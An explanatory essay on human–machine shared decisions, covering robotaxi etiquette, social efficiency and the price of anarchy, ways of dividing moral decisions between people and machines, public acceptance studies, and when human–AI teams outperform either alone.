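# Human–machine collaboration and social efficiency when people and autonomous machines share decisions

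## What does it mean to share decisions with machines, and how is social efficiency measured?

A shared decision is one whose outcome depends on the choices of both people and machines that act on their own. For example, when a driverless car and a car driven by a person reach a four-way stop at the same moment, one of them has to go first. The car on the right is supposed to go, but the pushier driver usually does. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, used to let the human go every time, as the reporter Katherine Bindley recounts in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). Waymo has since reprogrammed them to be "confidently assertive", on the grounds that a car that is too passive can disrupt traffic.

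By the summer of 2026 Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, so a change of this kind affects a great many junctions. The passenger waits less, the human driver across the junction loses a small privilege, and the people queuing behind may gain or lose depending on how well everybody guesses what the others will do. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whose time counts and how one adds it up.

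### Deciding with, through and alongside machines

The robotaxi is a machine agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses its own actions within limits set by people. Machine agents range from a scripted bot that buys a share whenever its price falls below a threshold to a language-model agent that reads and answers someone's mail. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call anything an agent when it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, so a robot may be an agent while it works and a piece of metal when its owner scraps it. They admit that this definition is shallow. It does not imply that the machine is morally accountable for what it does, so there can be a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the choice.

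Researchers differ on which machines to include. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) excludes recommender systems, which it classes as background infrastructure, whereas *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) includes them. Sharing a decision with a machine that ranks the news is rather different from sharing one with a machine that plays against you for money, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

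A person can decide with a machine. For example, a navigation program may propose a route that the driver can take or ignore, or a machine may act by default while a person holds a veto. The hope is for complementarity, which means that the person and the machine decide better together than either would alone. This standard is demanding, and a doctor who decides better with a program's help does not meet it if the program alone would have done better still.

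A person can also decide through a machine by delegating the decision to it. The principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the machine acts, does this by giving it rules, examples, a goal or plain-language instructions. Korinek and Balwit stress that delegation is worthwhile only if the agent has some discretion, because an agent allowed to do only what was foreseen cannot use its better knowledge or greater speed. The same discretion makes mistakes possible. The principal may misjudge what they want, fail to convey it, or convey it to a machine that turns it into the wrong action. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon", meaning his brother Jonathan, and the call wakes his boss instead.

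People also decide *alongside* machines, each making their own choices and all living with the result. People and machine agents in this position form a hybrid group. The driver at the four-way stop belongs to one without having agreed to it, whereas the passenger chose to decide through the machine when he ordered the ride. This difference is the reason to treat the three arrangements separately, even when a single car involves more than one of them. A bad adviser mostly harms the person who asked for advice, but a machine agent in traffic can harm people who have no dealings with its owner.

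### Adding up the benefits

Social efficiency is how close the total benefit to everyone affected comes to the highest total attainable. A public goods game shows how this works. In this kind of experiment players pay into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all of them, whether they paid or not. Suppose four players hold 10 each and the experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6. (The numbers are invented.)

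| Players who pay in all 10 | Each payer ends with | Each non-payer ends with | Group total | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 | 100% |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 | 91% |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 | 81% |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 | 72% |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 | 62.5% |

Every unit contributed becomes 1.6 units, so the group gains 0.6. The contributor gets back only a quarter of the 1.6, or 0.4, and so loses 0.6. A player who keeps all 10 units therefore ends up 6 better off than by contributing them, whatever the other three do. If all four keep their units, they end with 10 each, but if all four contribute everything, they end with 16 each. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating but all are better off if everyone cooperates.

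Economists often define efficiency differently. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change can make one party better off without making another worse off. The bottom row is not Pareto efficient, because moving to the top row would benefit all four players. The row with one free-rider is Pareto efficient unless the players can compensate each other. Its total is 6 short of the maximum, but no other pattern of contributions would help anyone without reducing the free-rider's 22. An outcome with the highest total is always Pareto efficient, but many Pareto-efficient outcomes have much lower totals, and some of them look like exploitation.

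Real markets tend to fall short of even the Pareto standard. In *Machine economies*, Hartwich, Rieger and colleagues (2023) list conditions under which bargaining would reach it: clear property rights, rational participants, no effect of wealth on how people behave, perfect information, and low transaction costs. They also discuss a field study of a local electricity market in which households set price limits and an automatic auction matched buyers with sellers. Buyers had said they would pay extra for green power but never placed such bids, and sellers refused to accept less than the utility company would pay them. Many bids failed to match, and the utility filled the shortages with power that was not green. Hartwich and colleagues attribute this to irrational people on both sides, which seems unfair to the sellers, who had no reason to accept less than the utility's price. The buyers are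 the better example of principals whose instructions to their machine did not match what they said they wanted.

Neither the group total nor Pareto efficiency measures fairness. A group in which one player holds 61 and three others hold 1 each has the same total, 64, as a group in which all four hold 16. If 64 is all there is to share, both are Pareto efficient. Korinek and Balwit contrast the plain sum, which they call utilitarian, with a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls that ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. The Rawlsian rule ranks the equal split higher because its worst-off player holds 16 instead of 1. The two rules can also rank real policies differently, for example when a machine saves a minute for each of a million commuters but seriously harms a few pedestrians.

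A sum of benefits leaves out duties as well as distribution, because it counts only consequences. If a machine raises the total by lying to one person for the modest benefit of many, most people think it has still done something it should not do. The lie could be entered as a negative number, but Korinek and Balwit point out that it is hard to say how large that number should be. People also disagree about what counts as a benefit, and voting may not settle the matter. With three voters and three options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that the group has no best option. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, given some modest requirements, no general method of combining individual rankings avoids this kind of problem unless one person dictates the result. Totals are still clear and informative in an experiment where everyone plays for the same money and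 the experimenter fixes the rules, but they become less so the further one moves from that setting.

### The price of anarchy, and a problem it misses

How much does a group lose when everyone looks after himself? The usual yardstick is the price of anarchy: the total cost when each serves himself, divided by the lowest total cost attainable. Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, give the exact form:

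price of anarchy = highest total cost at any Nash equilibrium ÷ lowest total cost of any outcome

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing his own choice alone. The ratio is never below 1, and a ratio of 1 means that selfishness does no harm. (For benefits one turns the fraction over. In the public goods game the best total is 64 and the selfish one 40, a ratio of 1.6.)

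The loss comes from externalities, which are effects on others that the person choosing does not bear. If *x* cars use a road and the trip takes each of them *t(x)* minutes, a driver deciding whether to take that road considers *t(x)*. But the driver also slows everyone else, adding *x* times *t′(x)* minutes to their combined travel time, where *t′(x)* is the extra delay to each car per added car, as *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2016) sets out. With 1,000 cars on the road and an extra delay of a hundredth of a minute for each, a new driver delays the others by a total of ten minutes without noticing.

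Where all vehicles are alike and delay rises in a straight line with traffic, selfish route choice makes total travel time at most 33% longer than under the best plan, a known result that *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) restates. This limit disappears when human drivers and self-driving cars share the roads, as Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018) prove with a two-road example in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*. To put numbers on their example, suppose 25 human drivers and 100 self-driving cars are making the same trip. The old road always takes ten minutes. The new road takes no time when empty and ten minutes when all 25 human drivers are on it; the self-driving cars can follow each other so closely that they add no delay. Since the new road is never slower, everyone takes it, and 125 cars spend ten minutes each, for a total of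 1,250 minutes. A planner would send the human drivers down the old road, where they would still need ten minutes, and leave the new road to the self-driving cars, which would then take no time. The total falls to 250 minutes. The price of anarchy, the ratio of the selfish total to the best one, is therefore 5 with four self-driving cars to each human driver. With nine to one it would be 10, and it keeps rising as the proportion of self-driving cars grows.

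Cars that cause no congestion do not exist, but Lazar and colleagues report other examples in which both kinds of car slow the traffic and the ratio still has no limit. Worst cases also don't predict typical outcomes. When Zanardi and colleagues trained simulated drivers to pursue their own interests in several street scenes, the results were close to the best attainable. No people took part, so these results are weak evidence of how people would drive among autonomous cars.

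Unlike the public goods game, the four-way stop is a coordination problem, in which people gain when their choices fit together and more than one combination works. Suppose two cars are waiting, and the one that goes first loses no time while the other loses 3 seconds. If both hang back, each loses 10 seconds, and if both go, they crash. There are two good solutions, one with each car going first, and the total loss in either is 3 seconds. Once the drivers have settled on one, neither has a reason to break it. Neither has to sacrifice much, but they need to agree on who goes first, quickly and usually without speaking.

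The price of anarchy here is exactly 1, since both equilibria have the lowest possible total delay. But two cars can still both wait and lose 20 seconds between them, which the measure leaves out because both waiting is not an equilibrium. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a similar case, in which a bystander filmed two driverless Waymos motionless at a junction while traffic built up, until one of them turned right. Why they stopped is unclear, but courtesy could cause such a standoff. A more generous player always raises the total in a public goods game, whereas the effect of yielding at a junction depends on who is opposite. A car that always yields works very well opposite a human driver who knows that it will, but badly opposite another car with the same program.

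### Aligned with the operator, or with everyone

Someone has to choose how assertively the car drives, and that person's interests may differ from those of other people on the street. Korinek and Balwit call a machine *directly* aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), regardless of the effects on third parties. They call it *socially* aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

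Korinek and Balwit use two examples to show how the failures differ. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out race to avoid racial bias. The program still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased choices. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program does not do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommender to keep people on a social network, learns that it is polarising them politically, and keeps running it. The recommender does what he wants, so the failure is social. In another version of the story, the polarisation dismays Mark. The same program then counts as a failure of direct alignment, because the classification depends on what the operator wants as well as on what the program does.

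In the public goods game, a machine agent serves its principal perfectly by keeping his 10 while the three other players contribute theirs. He gets 22 instead of 16, but the group gets 58 instead of 64. Better engineering would not fix this, because nothing has malfunctioned. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) make a related distinction between "vertical" problems, in which one principal wants a machine to obey, and "horizontal" problems, in which several principals have interests that all deserve weight. Horizontal problems call for bargaining, trust and credible promises, and often for laws or institutions.

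Because people disagree so much, Korinek and Balwit ask only that a socially aligned machine respect the rankings on which society broadly agrees, such as that saving lives is good and discriminating against minorities is bad. On other matters, operators may be free to do as they like. For example, a company whose program takes customers from a rival harms that rival, but most societies permit it. Social alignment is therefore different from maximising total benefit. A socially aligned machine can fall short of the highest total, and a machine that reaches it might do so in a way that nearly everyone condemns.

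### How machines change what a group achieves

Even a well-designed machine can change a group's results in ways its designer did not plan. Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. Their narrative review uses selected examples, so it is better at showing that each one occurs than at showing how often, but the scheme is useful and fits the public goods game well.

Machines act differently from people. If a bot that always pays in 10 joins three people who never do, without their knowledge, the total rises from 40 to 46 even though none of the people has changed anything. The difference can go in either direction. When it is systematic and concerns moral judgments or conduct, it is a case of moral divergence between the machines and the people around them.

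People also treat machines differently from other people. Suppose three people would each pay in if the fourth player were a person, but keep their money when they learn it is a bot. The bot still pays in, so the total is 46 instead of the 64 that four people would have made. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. Machines also interact with each other, and those interactions affect the result too.

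Finally, the presence of machines changes how people treat each other. Suspecting that some players are bots can make a person warier of everyone, including the human players, and someone used to exploiting a cooperative machine may go on to exploit people in groups without machines. The influence can also be good. In market experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, human traders behaved more rationally when trading algorithms were present, and price bubbles shrank. This route is the hardest of the three to study because the effect occurs between people, so an experimenter who records only interactions between people and machines will miss it.

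## How can a moral decision be divided between a person and a machine?

Sharing a moral decision means dividing up several jobs: noticing that the situation raises a moral question, setting out the options, choosing one, carrying it out and possibly stopping the act before it does harm. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020), from the Dutch research organisation TNO and Delft University of Technology, describes four ways to assign these jobs. Each is a "team design pattern", a reusable description of who does what and when a task is handed over, with a list of what the pattern requires and where it tends to fail.

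Making a moral decision can be separated from moral supervision, which means recognising that a situation has become morally sensitive. A person with authority over every moral decision may still make very few if nobody notices when one is needed.

Two scenarios illustrate the patterns. In the first, a surgeon and a surgical robot may have to decide whether to take a step in brain surgery that risks brain damage or to stop the operation, which would greatly shorten the patient's life. In the second, a surveillance drone searches an area for suspicious behaviour, profiles people by classifying their appearance and movements, and warns them. Profiling reduces people's privacy, but they may be less safe without it. Both scenarios mix slow choices with fast ones. In surgery, for example, a bleeding artery needs immediate attention, while disinfecting a wound can wait.

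Two of the four patterns are forms of veto, one has the machine refer difficult cases to a person, and one has people set the rules beforehand. Counting the two vetoes as one, there are five arrangements in all, ranging from plain advice to a machine that decides alone.

### From advice to autonomy

Suppose a drone over a public square picks out a man who has walked past the same doorway six times.

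If the machine only advises, the drone sends its footage to an operator and suggests profiling a passer-by it has flagged. The operator makes the judgement, and nothing more happens unless she agrees. But the drone has done much of the framing. Longo (2026) points out in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that when drone swarms are used in disaster response, software has already filtered, merged, scored and ranked whatever an operator sees. Here, the operator's options don't include the passers-by the drone did not flag. Advice also saves her little work, because she must still decide every case.

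Under a veto, the drone announces that it is about to profile the man and goes ahead unless the operator stops it. If she ignores the notice, the profiling proceeds, whereas ignoring a drone's advice would leave the man alone. Her silence doesn't show whether she agreed, hesitated or was watching another screen. Van der Waa and colleagues say a veto requires a machine that can halt and resume at any moment and a person who can anticipate morally sensitive decisions. The operator may lose track if she has many drones to follow, or grow drowsy if she has too little to do. In both cases the drones make the decisions she misses, and she may become a scapegoat for them.

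One way to divide a moral decision is to have the person watch only for moral questions and the machine explain the situation when the person interrupts. Suppose a surgeon interrupts a surgical robot to repair a complication, and the robot reminds him that the repair might leave the patient with a quality of life that the patient has said he does not want. The surgeon can then weigh the patient's wishes instead of acting on instinct. But the machine also influences the choice by selecting what to mention, and its explanation could bias the surgeon even if nobody intends it to.

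The machine can also handle routine cases itself and refer the rest to a person. The drone searches the square while the operator does other work. If it classes profiling the man as morally sensitive, it calls her, brings her up to date and helps her decide, perhaps by ruling out some options. This spares her hours of watching, but it leaves the machine to judge which cases are morally sensitive. If it wrongly classes the profiling as routine, she never hears of it. The handover also takes time, which matters mainly when the situation is urgent, such as when the man is about to attack someone.

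People can instead make their moral judgments beforehand. Designers ask them how they weigh privacy against safety (whom to ask is a separate question), build the answers into a decision model, and let the drone profile and warn without further help. If the drone then behaves badly, the designers can trace its decision back to the answers and ask again. This works only if people can state their values adequately and the model accurately reflects what they said.

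Finally, the machine may decide alone. Nobody has told the drone how to weigh privacy against safety, and nobody can stop it. In 2020 van der Waa and colleagues thought it was impossible in the short term, if not forever, to build a machine that could make a proper moral decision in any situation. They thought even the pattern with elicited values could not be implemented effectively with the methods of the day. They were writing before ChatGPT. A language model will now give a verdict on almost any moral case described to it, but whether anyone should act on that verdict is still an open question.

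| Arrangement | Who frames the options | Who judges | Who acts | Who can stop the act | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Mostly the machine | The person | The person, or the machine on her order | The person | Nothing happens |
| Veto | The machine | The machine, unless the person steps in | The machine | The person, if she is quick enough | The machine goes ahead |
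| Referral | The machine | The machine in routine cases, the person in the rest | The machine, or both together | The person, in cases that reach her | Routine cases go ahead and the others wait |
| Rules fixed in advance | People, beforehand | The machine, by people's rules | The machine | Usually nobody in time, though people can revise the rules | The machine goes ahead |
| Machine alone | The machine | The machine | The machine | Nobody | The machine goes ahead |

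### Nurses and software in a simulated pandemic

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) studied how professionals feel about working in these arrangements. They put experienced ambulance nurses in charge of a simulated emergency ward during a pandemic. The nurses had to send each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. In one version, the software advised the nurse. In another, it took the ordinary cases and referred the moral ones to the nurse. In a third, it made every decision under the nurse's supervision, using rules drawn from the nurse's own answers.

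Under the rules, a patient scored 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. The nurse had answered four questions about whether to give priority by age, profession, gender and family situation, and each stated preference added or subtracted 0.25. A total of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home. If a nurse stated a preference on all four questions, a severely ill patient disfavored by every preference would score 3 − 1 = 2 and go to the ward, while a patient with average symptoms favored by every preference would score 2 + 1 = 3 and go to intensive care. Few nurses seem likely to choose this at the bedside, yet it follows from answers that may each have seemed reasonable.

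When two patients had the same score and only one bed remained, the referring software passed both to the nurse, but the autonomous software gave the bed to whichever patient came first. "First come, first served" is itself a moral rule, and none of the four questions covered it.

The nurses felt in control when they could quickly see the consequences of the team's decisions. When the consequences emerged much later, the nurses felt less in control and less responsible. This is a drawback of fixing rules in advance, because a person may give an answer weeks before it affects a patient. The nurses made little use of the software's explanations during the task, although they later called them useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the reason was time pressure or too much trust in the software. Their study suggests that explanations are of little use to people who have no time to read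 them, but it was exploratory and relied on interviews and on nurses thinking aloud, so it cannot show which arrangement works best.

### A queue that cannot reject anyone

How a person and a machine divide a decision can depend on the outcome. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes that humanitarian aid software may build a queue of households for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The software scores households on seven criteria, predicts how they would fare, and orders them within the budget. A person sets the weights, judges the cases, and can veto the software's suggestions. The person can also ask why a household is ranked where it is, and get a definite answer because the score is largely a weighted sum.

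The asymmetry exists because wrongly putting a household in the queue wastes a reviewer's time, while wrongly turning one away deprives a family of aid. Wrongful exclusions are common. Nowak cites the Novissi programme in Togo, which ranked households from mobile-phone data and, in a rural evaluation, missed 53 per cent of those it should have reached. The geographic methods available to the government would have missed 55 to 67 per cent, so the software was probably no worse than what it replaced. That seems a fair reason to let software rank people, but a poor one to let it refuse them.

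The rule is weaker than it sounds when money is short, as it is now. Official development assistance fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, according to preliminary OECD figures. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 households apply, there is money for 300, and reviewers start at the top of the queue. If they approve everyone they see, the money runs out after household 300 and the other 700 get nothing. The software's ranking has then determined who gets the money, even though the software has rejected nobody. For the rule to have some effect, reviewers would also have to look at cases from the bottom of the queue, or households would need a way to ask for a review out of turn.

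Nowak does not regard human oversight as a guarantee, and the system is a long way from use. It has learned only from a synthetic population, whose preferences Nowak set in advance to test whether the model could recover them. The seven criteria will also stay secret until August 2030 so that they do not influence participants in the underlying study. Until then, explanations given to people outside the project can refer to the criteria only as A1 to A7.

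The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to Nowak's rule. It classes software as high-risk if it assesses eligibility for essential public assistance on behalf of public authorities, and it requires effective human oversight of such software. Software that a charity uses to rank its own caseload falls outside that category unless the charity acts for a public authority.

### Why a person might keep the last word

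In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that good judgment cannot be written down as rules. They take the idea from Aristotle, who held that a person of practical wisdom sees what a situation calls for without consulting rules. Their main examples are military. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant whom soldiers may legally attack, yet miss whatever makes it wrong to attack him at that moment. No one can train the system on every factor that might bear on the use of lethal force. They add that if developers could codify human powers of oversight, they probably would have done so already.

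Wood and Rebera's last remark does not show that a machine cannot acquire a skill that resists codification. A system trained on large amounts of data does not work from rules that anybody wrote down, which is why they call it opaque. Their point about training is stronger. In a case unlike anything in the data, an experienced person may notice that something is off while the machine carries on as usual. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a battlefield and a benefits office.

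The other main argument is that people affected by a decision should be able to ask someone why it was made. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from judgment. If a nurse's trained eye picks up things she cannot put into words, she cannot fully explain her decision either, and Nowak's seven weights would give a more exact answer. But people who ask why usually want more than an explanation. They want to mention the sick child who was not in the data, and to speak in person to someone who can change the decision.

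Including a person in a decision does not ensure that she has final control over it in practice. Engineers call a person "in the loop" if the system needs her approval to continue, and "on the loop" if it continues by itself but she can intervene. Wood and Rebera concede that in either role she may not understand the system, may trust it too readily, or may be too slow, as any human would be in high-frequency trading. Longo adds that an operator can remain formally responsible after losing any practical chance to interrupt the system.

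Wood and Rebera also suggest treating judgment as a finite resource. If they are right, an operator who spends all day approving obvious decisions has less judgment left for the cases that need it. Referral therefore looks better than a veto, but only if the machine can identify those cases.

### Why the machine might decide

Waiting for a person can also do harm. In the nurses' simulation, patients deteriorated while they waited for a decision, so sending every case to a human would have hurt some of them even if she had chosen wisely. Similarly, if a drone detects the start of an attack and a person can't respond in time, requiring her approval has the same effect as deciding to do nothing.

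Consistency and impartiality matter most where people have already agreed on the rule. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) define moral compliance as upholding moral rules for decisions that somebody else has already made. One of their examples is a clothing company that has promised not to buy from factories that use forced labour. People decide that forced labour is wrong, and software can then check every supplier against the same standard and log the result for auditors. The software has no financial stake in the result, while a human compliance officer has to face colleagues in sourcing or sales who want the cheap supplier approved.

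However, a machine can be biased without having a motive. The résumé program in Korinek and Balwit's example discriminated by race even though it had nothing to gain from doing so. Consistency can also be harmful when the rule is bad, because software applies the rule to everyone it covers, while an erratic official would still treat some people well. A machine's consistency and lack of motive are therefore much stronger arguments for letting it apply a rule, with some check on the results, than for letting it choose one.

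### What people accept

Most people in surveys dislike the idea of a machine making moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported a series of studies of this aversion. In one, participants rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death choices on the road. The driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80. The aversion remained even when the outcome was good. For a risky operation that saved a child from paralysis, a doctor scored 3.43 and a program 2.71. In a story about a missile strike, the gap between the scores for an officer and a program was not significantly different whether the strike succeeded or killed four children. Bigman and Gray trace the aversion partly to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Giving the program an emotional voice did not significantly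 change how acceptable people found it.

Limiting the machine to advice seemed to help more. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's operation, 4 chose the program, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the program. They treat this small study as inconclusive. Success rates also mattered. When the doctor and the program both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, only 7 per cent of participants chose the program, but 72 per cent chose it when its success rate rose to 95 per cent. So most people would give up a human decider for a large enough gain, at least when they saw the two rates side by side. More than a quarter still preferred the doctor, in effect accepting a failure rate five times as high.

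People may act differently under pressure than their judgements about a story would suggest. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) had 428 online participants play drone operators. In one scenario, toxic gas was spreading from a chemical factory and the operator had 30 seconds to choose where to send a drone with gas masks. The options might be an 83 per cent chance of saving 34 people, a 51 per cent chance of saving 87, or a 48 per cent chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to succeed, but it saves about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the others, so no choice is plainly right. In a second scenario, participants had to shoot down a terrorist's drone over people who might be killed.

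Each participant worked with a human expert and an AI expert. For some participants the experts only advised, and for others the experts chose and the participant could veto. The experts' suggestions were equally good. Participants thought the AI more capable (5.66 against 5.15 on average) but put more moral trust in the human (5.00 against 4.46). Many marked words such as "sincere" as not applicable to the AI. Participants overruled both experts about equally often in the first two decisions, but overruled the human more often in the third (46 per cent of the time against 39 for the AI) and fourth (43 against 38).

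Participants also held the AI less responsible for the harm than the human expert (2.64 versus 4.39 on a seven-point scale). They assigned some of the difference to the AI's programmer (3.69) and seller (3.81). They felt equally responsible themselves whether their expert was an AI or a human.

Tolmeijer and colleagues found almost no difference in trust, reliance or responsibility between an expert who advised participants and one who made decisions that participants could veto. This does not show that advice and veto are interchangeable. The researchers told all participants that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome, and excluded people who did not understand how to use the controls. Each mission also contained only four decisions, too few to test the main weakness of a veto, which is that attention fades or gets overloaded as cases pile up.

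These results do not really contradict Bigman and Gray's, because in both of Tolmeijer and colleagues' arrangements a person could still override the machine, which is close to what most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted for the child's operation. People can still resist advice because of its content. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett report four studies with 2,604 participants. They found that people expect a machine adviser to favour the greatest total benefit more than a human adviser would, and that people distrust advisers who reason this way.

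Compliance is the one role in which people seem to prefer the machine. Across five studies, Nyilasy and colleagues found that consumers rated an AI more favourably than a human at upholding existing rules, largely because they suspected only the human of ulterior motives. This finding and Bigman and Gray's can both be true, because Bigman and Gray asked about life-and-death dilemmas that no settled rule resolves. But consumers' ratings measure how impartial the AI seems, and a company could earn equally good ratings for an AI that enforces rules written to suit the company.

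## When do a person and a machine decide better together than alone?

Surveys of what people accept don't show whether their decisions improve when a machine takes part. Most arrangements short of full autonomy aim for complementarity, where the person and the machine decide better together than either would alone. This requires them to make their mistakes on different cases, because neither can correct a mistake that both make. Someone must also recognise which cases to leave to the person and which to the machine.

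A person and a machine make different mistakes only if something causes them to. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) mentions several causes that researchers have proposed, such as access to different information or different models of the world. An official who sees only the file that the software has already scored may not differ from the software in any of these ways.

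Suppose, as an invented example, that an office handles 100 cases, 80 routine and 20 unusual. The person gets 80 per cent of the routine cases and 90 per cent of the unusual ones right. The machine gets 95 per cent of the routine cases and 60 per cent of the unusual ones right.

| Who decides | Routine cases right (of 80) | Unusual cases right (of 20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 64 | 18 | 82 |
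| The machine | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| The machine on routine cases, the person on unusual ones | 76 | 18 | 94 |

Dividing the cases between the person and the machine gives six more correct answers than the machine alone, provided that somebody can tell routine cases from unusual ones. Sending a routine case to the person by mistake loses 0.15 correct answers on average, and sending an unusual case to the machine loses 0.30. If a third of each kind are sent to the wrong one, the office loses four correct answers on the routine cases and two on the unusual ones. Its total falls to 88, the same as if the machine decided everything, and sorting by coin toss would lower it to 85.

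### What happens on average

In most experiments, a person and a machine together do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, which puts studies with different measures on one scale. On average, the combinations scored much higher than people alone (+0.64) but lower than the better of the two alone (−0.23).

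The loss was −0.27 for decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed a gain of 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, because the person can supply the idea and the machine can fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

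Whether the person or the machine was better alone mattered more. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 where people were better and a loss of 0.54 where the machine was better. One experiment cited in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the machine 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the machine 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust a machine's answer. This is plausible, but the pooled data can't establish it.

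Most of those machines were simple classifiers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers and 1,955 results, they found a gain of 0.53 over people alone. Only 171 results also included the machine alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the person or machine alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so I would not rely on the second decimal place. But the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies. The agents include only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested are probably well behind those now in use.

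A person working with a much stronger machine can still do worse than the machine alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a model since replaced, had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an exception, in which people who ordered stock with a language model's help scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two working alone. Both the people and the model started with recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm.

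### Corrected errors and spoiled answers

When a person reviews a machine's answers, she corrects some errors and spoils some answers that were right. If she leaves alone every answer on which the two agree, then

team accuracy − machine accuracy = share of cases she corrects − share of cases she spoils

Reversing the roles in the same subtraction gives the team's advantage over the person. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that, under this condition, the team beats both the person and the machine if and only if both differences are positive.

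People add less as machines improve, partly because fewer errors remain to be caught, so fewer mistaken corrections are enough to cancel the gain. If a machine is right in 88 of 100 cases, a reviewer who catches half of its 12 errors corrects six, but overturning about 7 per cent of the correct answers would undo this. If the machine is right in 97 cases, catching half of its errors gains only 1.5 cases on average, and overturning about 1.5 per cent of the correct answers is enough to undo it.

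Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven clinical studies, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then decided. In three of them, the team did better than either the clinicians or the machine alone. In one of these three, 21 endoscopists assessed video clips of colorectal lesions. They were right 77 per cent of the time on their own, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent. The endoscopists often relied too much on the AI, abandoning a correct diagnosis in 540 of the 1,494 cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong. But they also corrected their diagnosis in 827 of the 1,078 cases in which only they had been wrong, so the AI's advice fixed more errors than it introduced.

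The machine was more accurate than the people in all four failures. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine wears away people's willingness to correct it, but their own counts suggest that people were too reluctant to accept its advice. In a study of knee scans with a simulated AI, radiologists who were right kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where the AI was wrong. When the radiologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 46 of 284 cases. The other three failures show the same imbalance. Asking clinicians to give their own answer before seeing the AI's may have contributed, although the three successful studies did this too.

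### Why confidence is a poor guide

Following whoever is more confident can fail even if the person and the machine are both perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that each is right in 90 per cent of the cases to which they assign 90 per cent confidence. Suppose a machine has 90 per cent confidence in each of 100 answers and gets ten wrong. If the person disagrees with it in 15 cases, including all ten errors, the machine is right in only a third of the disagreements, although its stated confidence in each is 90 per cent.

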